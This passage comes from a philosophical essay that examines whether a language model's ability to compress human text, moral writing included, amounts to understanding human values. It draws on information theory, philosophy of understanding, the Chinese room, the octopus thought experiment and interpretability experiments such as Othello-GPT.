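# Does compressing human text amount to understanding human values?

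## Compression, prediction and the argument from them

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every word that could come next in a text. Its developers train it on an enormous amount of human writing. The program predicts the next word, and the training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers, called weights, to make the word the writer actually used more probable. Lossless compressors, such as gzip, are an older kind of program. They use regularities in a file to store it in fewer bits (zeros and ones), and a second program can then restore the original exactly.

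Predicting text and compressing it are nearly the same task, and some computer scientists have concluded from this that compressing something well amounts to understanding it. Human values are a hard test of that idea. Much of what people write is moral discourse, text in which they judge, justify, blame, praise or argue about what to do, and a language model compresses it along with other text. If compression amounts to understanding, a model that compresses moral discourse well enough should understand what people value. The argument does not address whether the model would also act on that understanding.

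### Code length

The code length of a word, in bits, is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Take the sentence "He knew the figures were false when he gave them to her, so what he told her was a lie." If a model that has processed everything up to the last word gives "lie" a probability of 1/2, the word takes −log₂(1/2) = 1 bit to encode. A weaker model that gives "lie" a probability of 1/16 needs −log₂(1/16) = 4 bits. A word given a probability of 1 takes no bits, while a program that spreads probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 words needs about 15.6 bits for every word. As *tufazip* (He, 2026) puts it, doubling the probability of the right word saves one bit.

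The code length of a whole text is the sum of the code lengths of its words. The standard way to train a language model is to reduce its cross-entropy loss, which is the average code length per token (a word or a piece of one), as *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) explains. Training a model to predict text therefore also trains it to compress text.

### From predictor to compressor and back

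Arithmetic coding, a technique from the 1970s, turns these theoretical bit counts into an actual file. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1. The model divides the interval among the possible next words and gives each a slice as wide as its probability, so "lie" might get 0 to 1/2. The encoder keeps that slice, and the model divides it again among the words or marks that could follow. If a full stop comes next and the model gave it a probability of 1/4, the slice shrinks to 0 to 1/8. At the end of the text, the encoder writes down a binary number that identifies the final slice. Narrower slices need longer numbers, so improbable words take more bits. In this example, the slice is 1/8 wide and takes three binary digits, 1 bit for "lie" and 2 for the full stop.

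The decoder must run exactly the same model. It finds the slice in which the number falls, writes out the corresponding word and moves on to the next division. *High-Throughput LLM-Based Compression and What It Takes* (2026), an engineering study, lists the tokenizer (the routine that cuts text into tokens) and the coding parameters among the other things that must match. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) puts the overhead at no more than 2 bits for a complete text, however long.

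A compressor such as gzip can also be used to make predictions. One appends each candidate word to the text so far, compresses the result and measures how much the file grows. A word that adds 1 bit gets a probability of 1/2, and a word that adds 4 bits gets 1/16. *Language Modeling is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) used this method to make gzip complete photographs, row by row, from their left-hand part, and compared the results with those of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights. Neither produced a coherent picture, but gzip's were much noisier.

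In theory, compressors can make poor predictors. Mazor and colleagues call a compressor monotone if texts that come earlier in dictionary order also get codes that come earlier. Arithmetic coding has this property. They prove that next-word predictors and monotone compressors can be converted into each other with a loss of at most 2 bits. For other compressors, the conversion can fail badly if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most cryptographers believe these exist. If they do, an efficient compressor can shrink data from some sources to the theoretical minimum while every efficient predictor does poorly on the same data, with an excess loss that grows in proportion to the data's length. The popular claim that compression and prediction are the same is therefore a little too strong. But the argument about values only requires converting predictors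 into compressors, which is possible without conditions of this kind.

### Counting the model

The decoder needs the model, so the model's size should count too. Otherwise one could store the whole text inside the decoder and send an almost empty file. Description length, L(M) + L(D|M), prevents this by adding the bits needed to state a model M to the bits needed to state the data D given that model. A model that has merely memorised the data moves bits from the second term to the first without reducing the total. The sum is small only when a comparatively short model accounts for a large amount of data.

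Greene's measurements show how much this matters. One of the texts he tested is a work of moral discourse, *Magnifica humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on artificial intelligence of May 2026. Greene picked it because it appeared a year after the release of the Qwen3 models he was testing, so they had probably not seen it. Plain text takes 8 bits per byte. Gzip compressed the encyclical to 2.74 bits per byte, the smallest Qwen3 model to 0.71 and the largest he tried to 0.56. Encyclicals draw heavily on scripture and earlier encyclicals, which the models may well have memorized, so these figures probably overstate somewhat how well they compress unfamiliar text. The figures also leave out the models' weights. The smallest model takes up 600 megabytes and the encyclical 239 kilobytes, so when Greene included the weights, that model's figure rose to about 20,000 bits per byte.

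Delétang and colleagues had found the same thing on a larger scale in 2023. Chinchilla, a model trained mainly on text, compressed images and sound better than specialised formats did. According to their abstract, it reduced patches of photographs to 43.4% of their raw size, against 58.5% for PNG, and recorded speech to 16.4%, against 30.3% for FLAC. The detailed results in the same paper give 48.0% and 21.0% for Chinchilla, which still beat the specialised formats. These figures leave out the size of the model itself. The adjusted rate, which adds it to the compressed output, was about 14,000%, because Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight and each test set held one gigabyte. The same arithmetic applies to the models that have replaced it. Delétang and colleagues estimated that such a model can save more space than it takes up only on terabytes of data or more. Developers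 now train on that much text, so there could still be a net saving if the weights are counted against the whole training corpus.

A second way to measure compression avoids sending the model's weights. In prequential (or online) coding, sender and receiver start from identical untrained models. The sender encodes a first stretch of text, both sides train on it identically, the sender encodes the next stretch with the improved model, and so on. The total size is the sum of the code lengths plus the length of a short training program, so a model that learns slowly produces a larger total. The compressor tufazip, by He, works largely this way, although it starts from a small set of pretrained weights (4.33 megabytes). It compressed a billion bytes of Wikipedia to 105.39 megabytes, counting those weights and the decoder. A neural network that only predicts can therefore shrink human text more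 than ninefold.

### From Shannon to Sutskever

Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that no code can, on average, use fewer bits than the entropy of the source, which is the average of −log₂ of the true probabilities. The ideal compressor therefore uses the true probabilities. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a predictor for when those probabilities are unknown. It mixes the forecasts of every possible predicting program and gives a program of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so short programs count most. As Delétang and colleagues explain, its code length on any data exceeds that of any rival program by no more than the rival's own length, a fixed amount that matters less as the data grow. But no computer can run this predictor. Actual language models are at best a distant approximation, and *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026), a study of such idealised results, notes that they do not yet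 provide guarantees for concrete large language models.

Neither theorem is about understanding; Gregory Chaitin linked it to compression. His lecture *On the intelligibility of the universe* (2002) defended the thesis that "comprehension is compression", by which he meant explaining many facts with few assumptions. He treated a scientific theory as a computer program that calculates observations, and found an early form of the idea in Leibniz, who remarked in 1686 that a sufficiently complicated rule is indistinguishable from no rule. *Epistemology as Information Theory* (2005) added that any finite set of facts has a theory exactly as long as the facts. Such a theory compresses nothing and so, on his view, explains nothing. Chaitin's examples come from physics and mathematics, where a theory may fit on a page. Applying his thesis to a model with billions of weights that no one can read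 takes a further step.

The Hutter Prize, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter launched in 2006, pays for lossless compression of enwik9, a file containing the first billion bytes of a copy of the English Wikipedia from March of that year. An entrant has to beat the record by about one per cent, within limits on memory and running time, and the decompressor counts towards the compressed size. The smallest award is 5,000 euros. The organisers argue on their page *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* that Wikipedia is a fair snapshot of what humanity knows, so its ultimate compressor should "understand" all human knowledge (the quotation marks are theirs). In July 2026 Vladimir Ivanov lowered the record to 100.4 megabytes, about a tenth of the original size.

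Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, applied the view to language models in its boldest form. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever*, from March 2023, he argued that to predict the next token well is to "understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". He extended this to people, whose behaviour comes from thoughts, feelings and ideas, all of which he thought a model could deduce from next-token prediction. Queloz and Beckmann (2026) trace the tradition in *Why We Care About Understanding* and recount his example of a detective story. A program that always names the butler as the culprit will predict the ending badly, and to do better it needs some grasp of the facts, lies and motives in the plot.

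In a talk that August, recorded in a rough transcript titled *On Ilya Sutskever's "A Theory of Unsupervised Learning"*, Sutskever gave a more technical reason. When two files are joined and compressed together, a good compressor uses patterns in the first to save bits on the second. The bits saved, compared with compressing the files separately, measure the structure they share. One might imagine a compressor saving bits on the record of a custody hearing because it has already processed many family novels. Sutskever has since become more critical of existing models. In a second *Ilya Sutskever* interview in November 2025, he told Patel that they "generalize dramatically worse than people". That is compatible with what he said in 2023 if existing models do not yet predict well enough.

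### Which model, and which values

All of these claims concern prediction, so the argument is about base models, which are language models trained only to predict text. The chatbots people use have also been through post-training, which shapes a base model into an assistant, for example with human ratings or written principles. Sutskever told Patel that the common method uses human feedback to train a reward function, an automatic scorer, which then generates the signal that trains the model. The scorer gives high scores to answers that people approve of, which is a different aim from a short code length on human writing. If an assistant gives a thoughtful reply about a broken promise, post-training may be the reason, in which case the reply is poor evidence about what compression alone provides.

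"Human values" is also ambiguous. Stated values are what people say they value, or would judge when asked. Reflective values are what they would value after fuller information and careful thought. A father may sincerely say he values honesty above everything, then change his mind after seeing how a blunt truth hurt his daughter. Text contains many stated values and some accounts of people changing their minds, but nobody has written down what humanity would conclude after thinking everything through. In the 2023 interview, Sutskever suggested asking a good enough model what a person of great insight and wisdom would do, even if no such person exists. He expected the model to extrapolate from the ordinary people in its data. A claim that a model has captured reflective values depends on a similar extrapolation, much more than a claim about stated values does.

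### The argument in four premises

Put together, the tradition supplies an argument about values that runs as follows.

1. Predicting text is compressing it.
2. Compressing well requires grasping structure, and grasping structure is understanding.
3. The structure grasped is that of the subject, not only that of the text.
4. Human values, the subject of moral discourse, have a structure that can be grasped this way.

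So a good enough compressor of moral discourse understands human values.

The first premise is mathematical, and it holds in the direction the argument requires. The second premise makes two claims, that good compression requires finding structure and that finding structure is enough for understanding. Even if the claim about compression is true, understanding may take something more, such as the ability to explain, which is a requirement in several philosophical accounts.

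The sentence about the false figures illustrates the third premise. A model could give "lie" a high probability because that word often appears soon after "false" and "told her". It could also do so because it represents, in some form, a man saying something he knows is untrue, and has learned that people call this lying. Either way, "lie" might take exactly 1 bit to encode in this sentence. The third premise is that a good enough compressor ends up predicting in the second way.

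The fourth premise is that people's moral verdicts follow a pattern that a predictor of text can find. If they followed no pattern, a model could only memorise them one at a time, and L(M) would grow as fast as L(D|M) shrank. This is the only premise specific to values. The other three would work equally well in an argument about chess or geology, so someone could accept the argument for those subjects and still reject it for ethics.

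## Compression and understanding

The second premise is that compressing well requires grasping structure, and that grasping structure is understanding. Whether this is true depends on what understanding is. Philosophers have written a great deal about that question, but few of them mention compression, and the computer scientists who equate understanding with compression have said little about what understanding is.

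### What philosophers mean by understanding

A girl whose father tells her that faulty wiring burned down their house knows why it burned down, but her understanding is poor if she has no idea how a wire could start a fire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) surveys several views of what someone like her is missing.

According to Stephen Grimm, she is missing a grasp of how things in the world depend on one another. He compares this grasp to a map of variables that lets a person work out how changing one would affect the others. An electrician, for example, can tell that a working fuse would have cut the current before the wire overheated. Jonathan Kvanvig instead emphasizes connections among a person's beliefs, such as seeing which pieces of information explain or support others. *Compressing Graphs* (Morales Carbonell, 2023) recounts Gardiner's thought experiment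 about two robots that have exactly the same facts. Alpha stores them as a list, and Beta stores them with links between related facts. Gardiner argues that Beta is better off, and that adding more facts to Alpha's list could never make up for the missing links.

Other philosophers tie understanding to explanation. Michael Strevens holds that understanding something requires an explanation of it, and Kareem Khalifa holds that understanding is knowing a correct explanation. Bradford Skow objects that someone can know that litmus paper turned red because it touched acid, which is a correct explanation, without understanding why it turned red. Grimm thinks Skow's standard is too demanding, because people understand why their eyes water when they chop onions even if they know nothing about the chemistry.

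Michael Friedman and Philip Kitcher defended a view closer to Chaitin's, that people understand more when they can derive more facts from fewer assumptions. Newton's laws, for example, explain the motion of both falling apples and the Moon. Friedman was answering Carl Hempel, who distrusted talk of understanding because a bad explanation can leave people feeling that they understand. Friedman replied that knowledge also has a psychological side, yet few people conclude that it is merely subjective.

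Several philosophers, among them Catherine Elgin, Henk de Regt and Alison Hills, stress what understanding enables a person to do. A mechanic who understands engines can make sense of one she has never seen, and can say what would happen if somebody changed a part. People who can do this usually also grasp how things are connected and have at least some ability to explain them. But a program might deal well with new cases without being able to explain any of them, and these philosophers would then disagree about whether it understood.

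### Wilkenfeld's account

Daniel Wilkenfeld brought compression into the philosophical debate with *Understanding as Compression* (2019), which begins with his logic students. Just before an exam, some of them might be able to recite more facts about logic than he could, including a memorised derivation of 20 or 30 steps. He instead remembers some basic facts and rules and rebuilds the derivation when he needs it. In his view, being able to do this is what it means to understand logic, not just an effect of understanding it.

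Wilkenfeld's definition compares two people in a given context. One understands an object better than the other to the extent that she can generate more useful information about it from a shorter description, using an accurate representation of the object and a process for unpacking it. Some of that information must be relevant in that context. An object can be anything a person can understand, from a proof to a friend. Wilkenfeld measures the description's length as L(M) + L(D|M), as set out earlier.

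He requires the information to be useful because some information about a subject has nothing to do with understanding it. For example, a student who could list the fonts in a logic textbook would have information connected with logic, but it would earn her no marks in a logic exam. The context determines which kind of information counts. Producing more of that kind is better, even if nobody asks for it.

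Wilkenfeld argues that understanding is more than useful knowledge, because a person who understands can apply what she has to new cases. Being able to produce whole new proofs from a mathematical theory is better than being able to derive only one new result from it. So the ratio between what a person stores and what she can produce matters, and that ratio measures compression.

Wilkenfeld's account can also incorporate parts of rival accounts. Strevens thinks a good explanation leaves out whatever made no difference. In one of his examples, Rasputin survived poisoned cakes and then drowned, so an explanation of his death should mention the river but not the cakes. Wilkenfeld's account also leaves out the cakes, because they would take up space without yielding anything useful about how Rasputin died.

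Noisy data cause more trouble for Wilkenfeld's definition. He considers 22 data points scattered around a simple quadratic curve. A much more complicated curve, with an x¹⁰ term, can follow the points more closely by also fitting the noise. He concedes that his definition favours the complicated curve for someone who wants to understand only those 22 points. It favours the quadratic only when the aim is to understand how the points fit into the wider world, because the quadratic predicts new points better. For a language model, this means that a short code length on the training text is weaker evidence of understanding than one on text the model has never processed.

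Wilkenfeld limits his account to persons. *Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) extends it to AI systems, and the argument about values would need the same extension. But extending the account removes its best answer to some of the cases below, which is that it applies only to persons.

### Queloz and Beckmann's account

Queloz and Beckmann agree that understanding and compression go together but deny that they are the same thing. By their definition, a system understands a domain if and only if it has a structure-sensitive model of the domain that helps to predict and compress data from it. A structure-sensitive model is an internal representation that preserves the relations among the parts of the domain.

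Suppose a woman has worked out that her brother cannot bear to be pitied. She can predict that he will turn down a loan and that he will not tell their parents when he loses his job. Her understanding lies in what she has grasped about him. Because most such episodes follow from it, she does not have to remember each one separately. Queloz and Beckmann call compression the "representational shadow" of understanding.

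They measure the depth of understanding by how compact the model is, how well it predicts new data and how much it covers. Their main example is astronomy. Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of the planets very precisely but could not predict them. Johannes Kepler found three laws in Brahe's records. Under one of them, the square of a planet's year, in Earth years, equals the cube of its average distance from the Sun, in multiples of the Earth's distance. Mars is 1.524 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is. The cube of 1.524 is about 3.54, and the square root of that is 1.88, which is the length of a Martian year in Earth years. Anyone who knows the law can therefore keep only the distances and calculate the years from them. Isaac Newton then explained why Kepler's laws hold, with laws that also cover moons and comets.

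Nobody can directly observe such a model in another person. Queloz and Beckmann think people developed the concept of understanding because they need to know whom to trust and learn from, and rarely have a long enough record to judge them by. A patient cannot watch her doctor treat hundreds of people, but she can ask why he chose this drug and what he would do if it failed.

They list five indicators that people use to make such judgements: principled explanation, accurate prediction, success on hard cases, handling of counterfactuals, and patterned error. Someone who understands lying can explain what makes a statement a lie and predict which new statements people will call lies. She can handle a hard case, such as a true statement meant to mislead. If asked about the man who knowingly gave false figures, she can say what would change if he had believed them. She will sometimes be wrong,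 but her mistakes will have a pattern. If she thinks that every lie must be false, she will make the same mistake each time someone tries to lie but accidentally tells the truth.

Queloz and Beckmann say these indicators are fallible but work because it is hard, "at least for human agents", to satisfy them all without having the model. This is hard for people partly because they cannot memorise enough answers, but a language model can store far more than any person. Its training text also contains many explanations, so it may be able to repeat a good one. Hard cases and counterfactuals unlike anything in the training text are therefore better evidence.

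#### Opaque understanding

Human understanding has to fit into human heads. People also have to demonstrate it to those who rely on them and pass it on to students. Queloz and Beckmann argue that these demands push people towards short statements of principle, and they express the balance in a formula. A learner looks for the model M that minimises

L(future data | M) + λL(M),

where λ (lambda) says how much a short model matters compared with accurate prediction. Since nobody has the future data yet, learners use past data in their place, and risk picking up coincidences that will not recur. A high λ reduces that risk and also makes the model easier to teach. A physicist looking for a unifying law may set λ high, while an ethnographer attending to the details of one culture may set it lower.

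Developers choose a language model's number of weights in advance, and training then mostly reduces the code length of the text. Training does not require that people be able to understand how the model works. Queloz and Beckmann expect systems developed under these conditions to end up with what they call opaque understanding, which means they predict well but their models are too complicated for anyone to state or pass on. They include many deep learning systems and large climate models. A chatbot can write a fluent explanation of almost anything, but that explanation is more generated text and may not describe how the model reached its answer.

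Philosophers disagree about whether opaque understanding is really understanding. Those who define understanding as having an explanation have reason to say it is not. Linda Zagzebski ties understanding to being able to give reasons, and it sounds odd to say that a historian understands the American Civil War but cannot explain anything about it. Queloz and Beckmann treat explanation as a sign of understanding and a way of sharing it. They point to the chess grandmaster who can tell which side has the better position but cannot say why, and they think practical wisdom, the ability to judge well without rules, is often like this. The example supports their view well, because it would be strange to say that a grandmaster who wins game after game from positions she has never seen does not understand chess. The second premise needs this more permissive view, because good compression does not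 guarantee the ability to explain.

### A table of answers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block argued that a machine could answer every question sensibly and have no intelligence at all. In his example, programmers write down every possible one-hour conversation in which one side talks like a sensible person. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds a conversation that begins with that remark and prints the next line. After each reply from the judge, it finds a conversation that begins with everything said so far and again prints the next line. Every answer makes sense because the programmers thought of it beforehand.

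Block concluded that intelligence depends on both a system's behaviour and how the system produces it. He did not think the process has to be human. He wrote that if Martians turned out to think by quite different mechanisms, it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the linguistic behaviour of Block's machine, not its inner processes, reveals its lack of intelligence. If so, it would give us no reason to examine a system's inner processes when judging its intelligence.

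For anyone who shares Block's intuition, the table is a counterexample to the idea that good answers are enough for understanding, but not to the idea that good compression is enough, because the table compresses very badly. Even if only two words could sensibly come next at each point in a 1,000-word conversation, there would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰ conversations, or about 10³⁰¹, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Using the table to predict sensible conversation could give a short L(D|M), but L(M) would be enormous.

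This shows that the second premise has to count the size of the model, since the table would score well on code length alone. Shrinking the table to a reasonable size would require using patterns in what sensible people say, for example that someone who has just mentioned her husband's death is unlikely to welcome a joke. A version small enough to fit on a computer would no longer be a lookup table. No actual language model could therefore be Block's machine, although a model can still contain many memorised passages.

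*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) compares two programs on a smaller problem, predicting how far an object will fall in a given time. LOOK-UP has a table of measurements, and EQUATION calculates d = ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity. On one test LOOK-UP gets 83% right and EQUATION only 76%, because the formula ignores air resistance. Someone who equates understanding with test scores would have to prefer LOOK-UP, while someone who looks at how the programs work would prefer EQUATION, because it represents how distance depends on time. A new question can settle the choice in favour of EQUATION even for people who care only about performance. If the table has no entry for 3.7 seconds, LOOK-UP has no answer, while EQUATION gives about 67 metres. EQUATION is also the better compressor once there are enough measurements to predict, since the formula stays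 the same length and the table keeps growing.

### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He reads no Chinese. The rules, which identify symbols only by their shapes, specify which symbols to hand out in response to those that come in. The people outside know that the incoming symbols are a story and questions about it, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he does not understand a word of the story. Searle argued that a computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so it does not understand the story either.

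Searle's target was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In Searle's example, a man gets a burnt hamburger in a restaurant and storms out without paying. A reader asked whether the man ate the hamburger will say no, although the story does not mention it. Schank's program could answer such questions because it stored a representation of what people know about restaurants. It therefore had a crude model of its subject rather than just a lookup table, and by Queloz and Beckmann's definition it might count as understanding restaurants a little. Searle thought the model made no difference. "Whatever purely formal principles you put into the computer", he wrote, a person could follow them without understanding anything. If he is right, no program understands anything just by running, however well it compresses, and the second premise fails for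 chess and geology as well as for ethics.

The best-known reply is that Searle is only one part of a larger system that includes the rules and stores of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, so that the whole system would be inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese. But his answer assumes that if a person does not understand something, no part of that person does, which is not obvious. When people catch a ball, their brains work out how far away it is by comparing the images from their two eyes, though most of them know nothing about this calculation. Part of a person can evidently keep track of things that the person could not describe.

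Searle's better answer is that the part of him that speaks English knows "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the part that handles Chinese only matches one squiggle with another. One could accept that a program has found structure and still doubt that the structure is about hamburgers. That doubt applies to the third premise, that the structure a compressor finds belongs to the subject and not just to the text.

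People may also disagree about what "understanding" means. Chen and colleagues note that some people think it requires a certain kind of conscious experience. Compression will not convince those people of the second premise, since a short code length is no evidence that a system feels anything. The premise is more plausible in the functional sense that Queloz and Beckmann use, in which understanding a subject means having a working model of it. The argument about values can be made in that sense, but its conclusion then leaves open whether the system experiences anything.

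### One symbol for all of logic

In logic, more compression can seem to bring less understanding. Textbooks use several connectives, such as "and", "or", "not" and "if". In 1913 Henry Sheffer showed that one is enough, the Sheffer stroke, written A ↑ B and meaning "not both A and B". "Not A" becomes A ↑ A, and "A or B" becomes (A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B), meaning that A and B are not both false. Four years later Jean Nicod showed that a single axiom in this notation was enough for all of propositional logic, the logic of these connectives.

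This theory is about as economical as a theory can be, but almost nobody can reason in it. Paul Humphreys used the example in 1993 against the view, associated with Friedman and Kitcher, that understanding consists in deriving more from less. The example refutes the simplest version of that view, in which fewer assumptions always mean more understanding.

Queloz and Beckmann reply that one has to count the data as well as the model. Using a single connective makes L(M) shorter but L(D|M) longer, because "A or B" grows from three symbols to seven, without counting brackets. The model is shortened only once, while the data gets longer with every "or", so the total description gets longer over any substantial amount of reasoning. A logician could avoid this by introducing "or" as an abbreviation, but that would put the old connectives back. Wilkenfeld adds that most people could only learn such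 a system by rote. He remembers a fellow graduate student who memorised an entire proof about a Sheffer-stroke system for an exam and would have been lost if he had forgotten one step.

The premise survives this case if "compressing well" means making the total short. Yet Sheffer's discovery taught logicians how the connectives are related, even though it did not help them reason about everyday matters. It was also of practical interest, since the stroke corresponds to what engineers call a "universal gate", as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Sheffer Stroke* notes. Whether a compression improves someone's understanding therefore depends partly on what she is trying to understand.

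### Zip files and shorthand

A program that makes .zip files can compress a folder of love letters without understanding anything about love, so compression alone is not understanding. Wilkenfeld answers such examples by saying that his account concerns what people can use. No person would remember a proof by storing patterns in its strings of symbols, though a computer might. Without this limit to people, the account would seem to imply that a zipped logic textbook understands logic slightly better than an unzipped one. The limit is reasonable for a theory of human understanding, but a defender of the argument about values cannot use it, because that argument is about machines.

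Queloz and Beckmann have an answer that does apply to machines. A zip program looks for repeated strings and for symbols that occur more often than others. It finds real patterns in the text's spelling and phrasing, so Delétang and colleagues could use gzip to make predictions, but the predictions were poor because those patterns are shallow.

Stronger compression alone does not solve the problem, because the total saving does not show how much each kind of regularity in the text contributed. In Greene's tests, the largest Qwen3 model compressed the Pope's encyclical to about a fifth of the size that gzip did. If the model's own size is not counted, the extra saving must come from regularities that gzip misses. Some of these are grammatical, and some come from familiar passages of scripture. Others may come from what the Church teaches about human dignity and how the parts of that teaching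 relate.

Queloz and Beckmann illustrate the difficulty with a story about a stenographer. Kepler compressed Brahe's records by finding the laws of planetary motion. A stenographer could also compress them by inventing short signs for recurring terms, and if the catalogue were wordy enough, she might save more space than Kepler did. But if a rival had replaced all of Brahe's observations with invented ones, her shorthand would have compressed them just as well, while Kepler's laws would have been useless. Her shorthand could help compress other catalogues written in the same style, but nobody could use it to predict where Venus will be next month.

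So a person can compress the records of a subject well without understanding the subject. This leaves two parts of the second premise. Good compression, with the size of the model counted, requires grasping some structure, and grasping the structure of a subject is understanding it in the functional sense. Queloz and Beckmann say the question to ask about any compression is "the structure of what?"

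Structure in language can be deep. A model that has captured English grammar has found something much deeper than a list of common word pairs, even if it has learned nothing about the world. A model can also use both Kepler's method and the stenographer's, since both save bits. A short code length for "lie" in the sentence about the false figures could therefore come from either method or both, so it does not show which structure the model has compressed.

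## The structure of a text and the structure of its subject

According to the third premise, a good enough compressor finds the structure of the subject, not only of the text. This is hard to test on ethics because people disagree about what the structure is. The rules of a board game and the law of gravity are well established, so researchers have trained models on subjects like these and checked what the models learned.

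### From word pairs to laws

Surface statistics are patterns in how words occur together in a body of text that don't represent what the text is about. The simplest way to collect them is to count. A program that has counted which words follow "the best pet is a" can predict "dog" or "cat" without representing anything about animals. A model that represents the structure of the subject can also handle cases that nobody has written about.

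Much of what language models learn lies between these two. After the words "The keys to the cabinet", a program that looks only at the last word will probably continue with "is", but grammar requires "are". The survey *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) reports that modern models are sensitive to such rules. In one experiment, models trained on text that always put subjects next to their verbs still chose the right verb when many words came between them. In another, a model's verbs agreed with their subjects less reliably after researchers erased the information about singular and plural from its internal activity.

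These rules are still about language. A model that connects the Golden Gate Bridge with San Francisco has learned a fact about the world, and it would get further by finding a law from which many facts follow. These are points on a scale, and a model can reach different points in different subjects. It might have learned laws of arithmetic but little more than stock phrases about wine.

### The octopus

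Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that no amount of text can take a model from language to the things language is about. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate by them, so understanding an expression means recovering the intention behind it. Because most intentions concern things outside language, such as an open window, a model trained only on text gets the expressions but never the intentions.

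"Climbing towards NLU" illustrates this with a story. Two English speakers live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is good at finding patterns, and it learns to predict how the second islander will answer the first. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering in the second islander's place. Small talk goes well. When the first islander sends plans for a coconut catapult, the octopus has no idea what a coconut is, but it can reply "Cool idea, great job!" because the second islander often said that. But when a bear chases her and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus cannot help her.

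Part of this argument is a prediction about performance, and that prediction has not held up. When Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears. Post-training may explain some of the improvement, but it is no longer plausible that a system that cannot see must be useless in such a conversation.

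The other part is about meaning, and good performance does not refute it. Gomes and Shyam (2024), in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, answer it by asking what the octopus could know. Nobody has seen a quark with the naked eye, but physicists infer facts about quarks from numbers and graphs on screens, using theories that rest on earlier inferences. Gomes and Shyam adopt the philosopher Alexander Bird's view that any knowledge can be evidence for more knowledge, even if it was inferred. Newton, for example, reasoned from laws that Kepler had inferred. The islanders' messages also contain knowledge, because the islanders have seen their islands. If the islanders reported enough of it, Gomes and Shyam conclude, the octopus "just might know what is up". They restrict this to knowledge that sentences can express, which excludes knowing how to ride a bicycle.

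The comparison with quarks has a weakness. Physicists already understood words like "heavier" and "faster" when they began to study quarks, while the octopus starts with no words. Physics shows that knowledge can extend far beyond what people perceive, but not that it can begin without perception.

In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Kelly worries instead that compression preserves recurring patterns but loses the links between particular claims and the evidence for them. People lose many of these links too. Bird still knows the melting point of lead, though he doesn't remember how he learned it. Unlike a model with access only to its weights, however, a person can look it up again.

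The octopus argument may also apply less to some moral words, such as "justice", than to "coconut", because nobody can point to justice. Millière and Buckner describe a proposal by Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill that such words get their meaning from their connections with other concepts, which people's writing reveals in great detail. On that view, the octopus could learn a good deal about justice from the islanders' quarrels over coconuts. It would have more trouble with "cruelty", which is hard to separate from pain. Millière and Buckner doubt whether statistical links between words amount to the connections that the proposal requires.

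The third premise requires the octopus to represent how things on the islands are related, but not to recognise a coconut when it sees one. Experiments can test whether a predictor can represent such relations.

### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then become the player's. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves such as "E3, D3, C5". Like the octopus, it received messages about a world it could not observe. Gomes and Shyam report that 99.99% of the moves it predicted were legal, compared with 6.71% for an untrained version.

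To find out how, researchers used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect a given concept in a model's internal activity. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained 64, one for each square. Earlier attempts to find simple codes for "black" and "white" had failed, so they looked for "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move. Their probes recovered the whole board almost perfectly. The researchers then altered the internal activity to change what it encoded about a square, and the model began to predict moves that fitted the altered board. The model was therefore using the board information that the probes had detected.

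Later work has complicated this 2023 result. Othello-GPT seems to compute the state of the board using many separate rules, some of which apply only in narrow cases, such as when a player has just moved to A4 and the neighbouring squares are in a particular state. Researchers call this a "bag of heuristics".

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models of this kind rely on the board when they learn something new. They trained their own models on 20 million games, then invented small tasks in which every board position had an arbitrary label, 0 or 1. For each task, they gave a model a few examples and looked at how it labelled other games. A model that organises games by board position should give the same label to two games that reach the same position by different moves. Across many such tasks, it should often give different labels to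 games that reach different positions.

A transformer (the usual design for language models) trained to predict Othello moves scored 0.703 on the first of these measures, where 1 is perfect. An identical network that had never been trained on Othello scored 0.708. The trained model did worse on the second measure, scoring 0.624 against the other network's 0.843. Learning to predict moves had not made the transformer more likely to use the board for a new purpose.

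A further test by Vafa and colleagues suggests why. They trained a model to reconstruct the board. Many of its boards were wrong, yet the legal moves on them often matched those on the real board exactly. Two positions that allow the same moves are interchangeable for a program that only has to predict legal moves, so telling them apart does little to improve its predictions. Othello-GPT supports the third premise to the extent that a predictor found part of its subject's structure from a list of moves alone, but the part it found was the part that helped it predict.

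### The orbit experiment

Vafa and colleagues also tested whether a model could go from predicting orbits, as Kepler did, to learning Newtonian mechanics. They simulated planets moving around suns and trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million sequences of positions. It predicted new orbits with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

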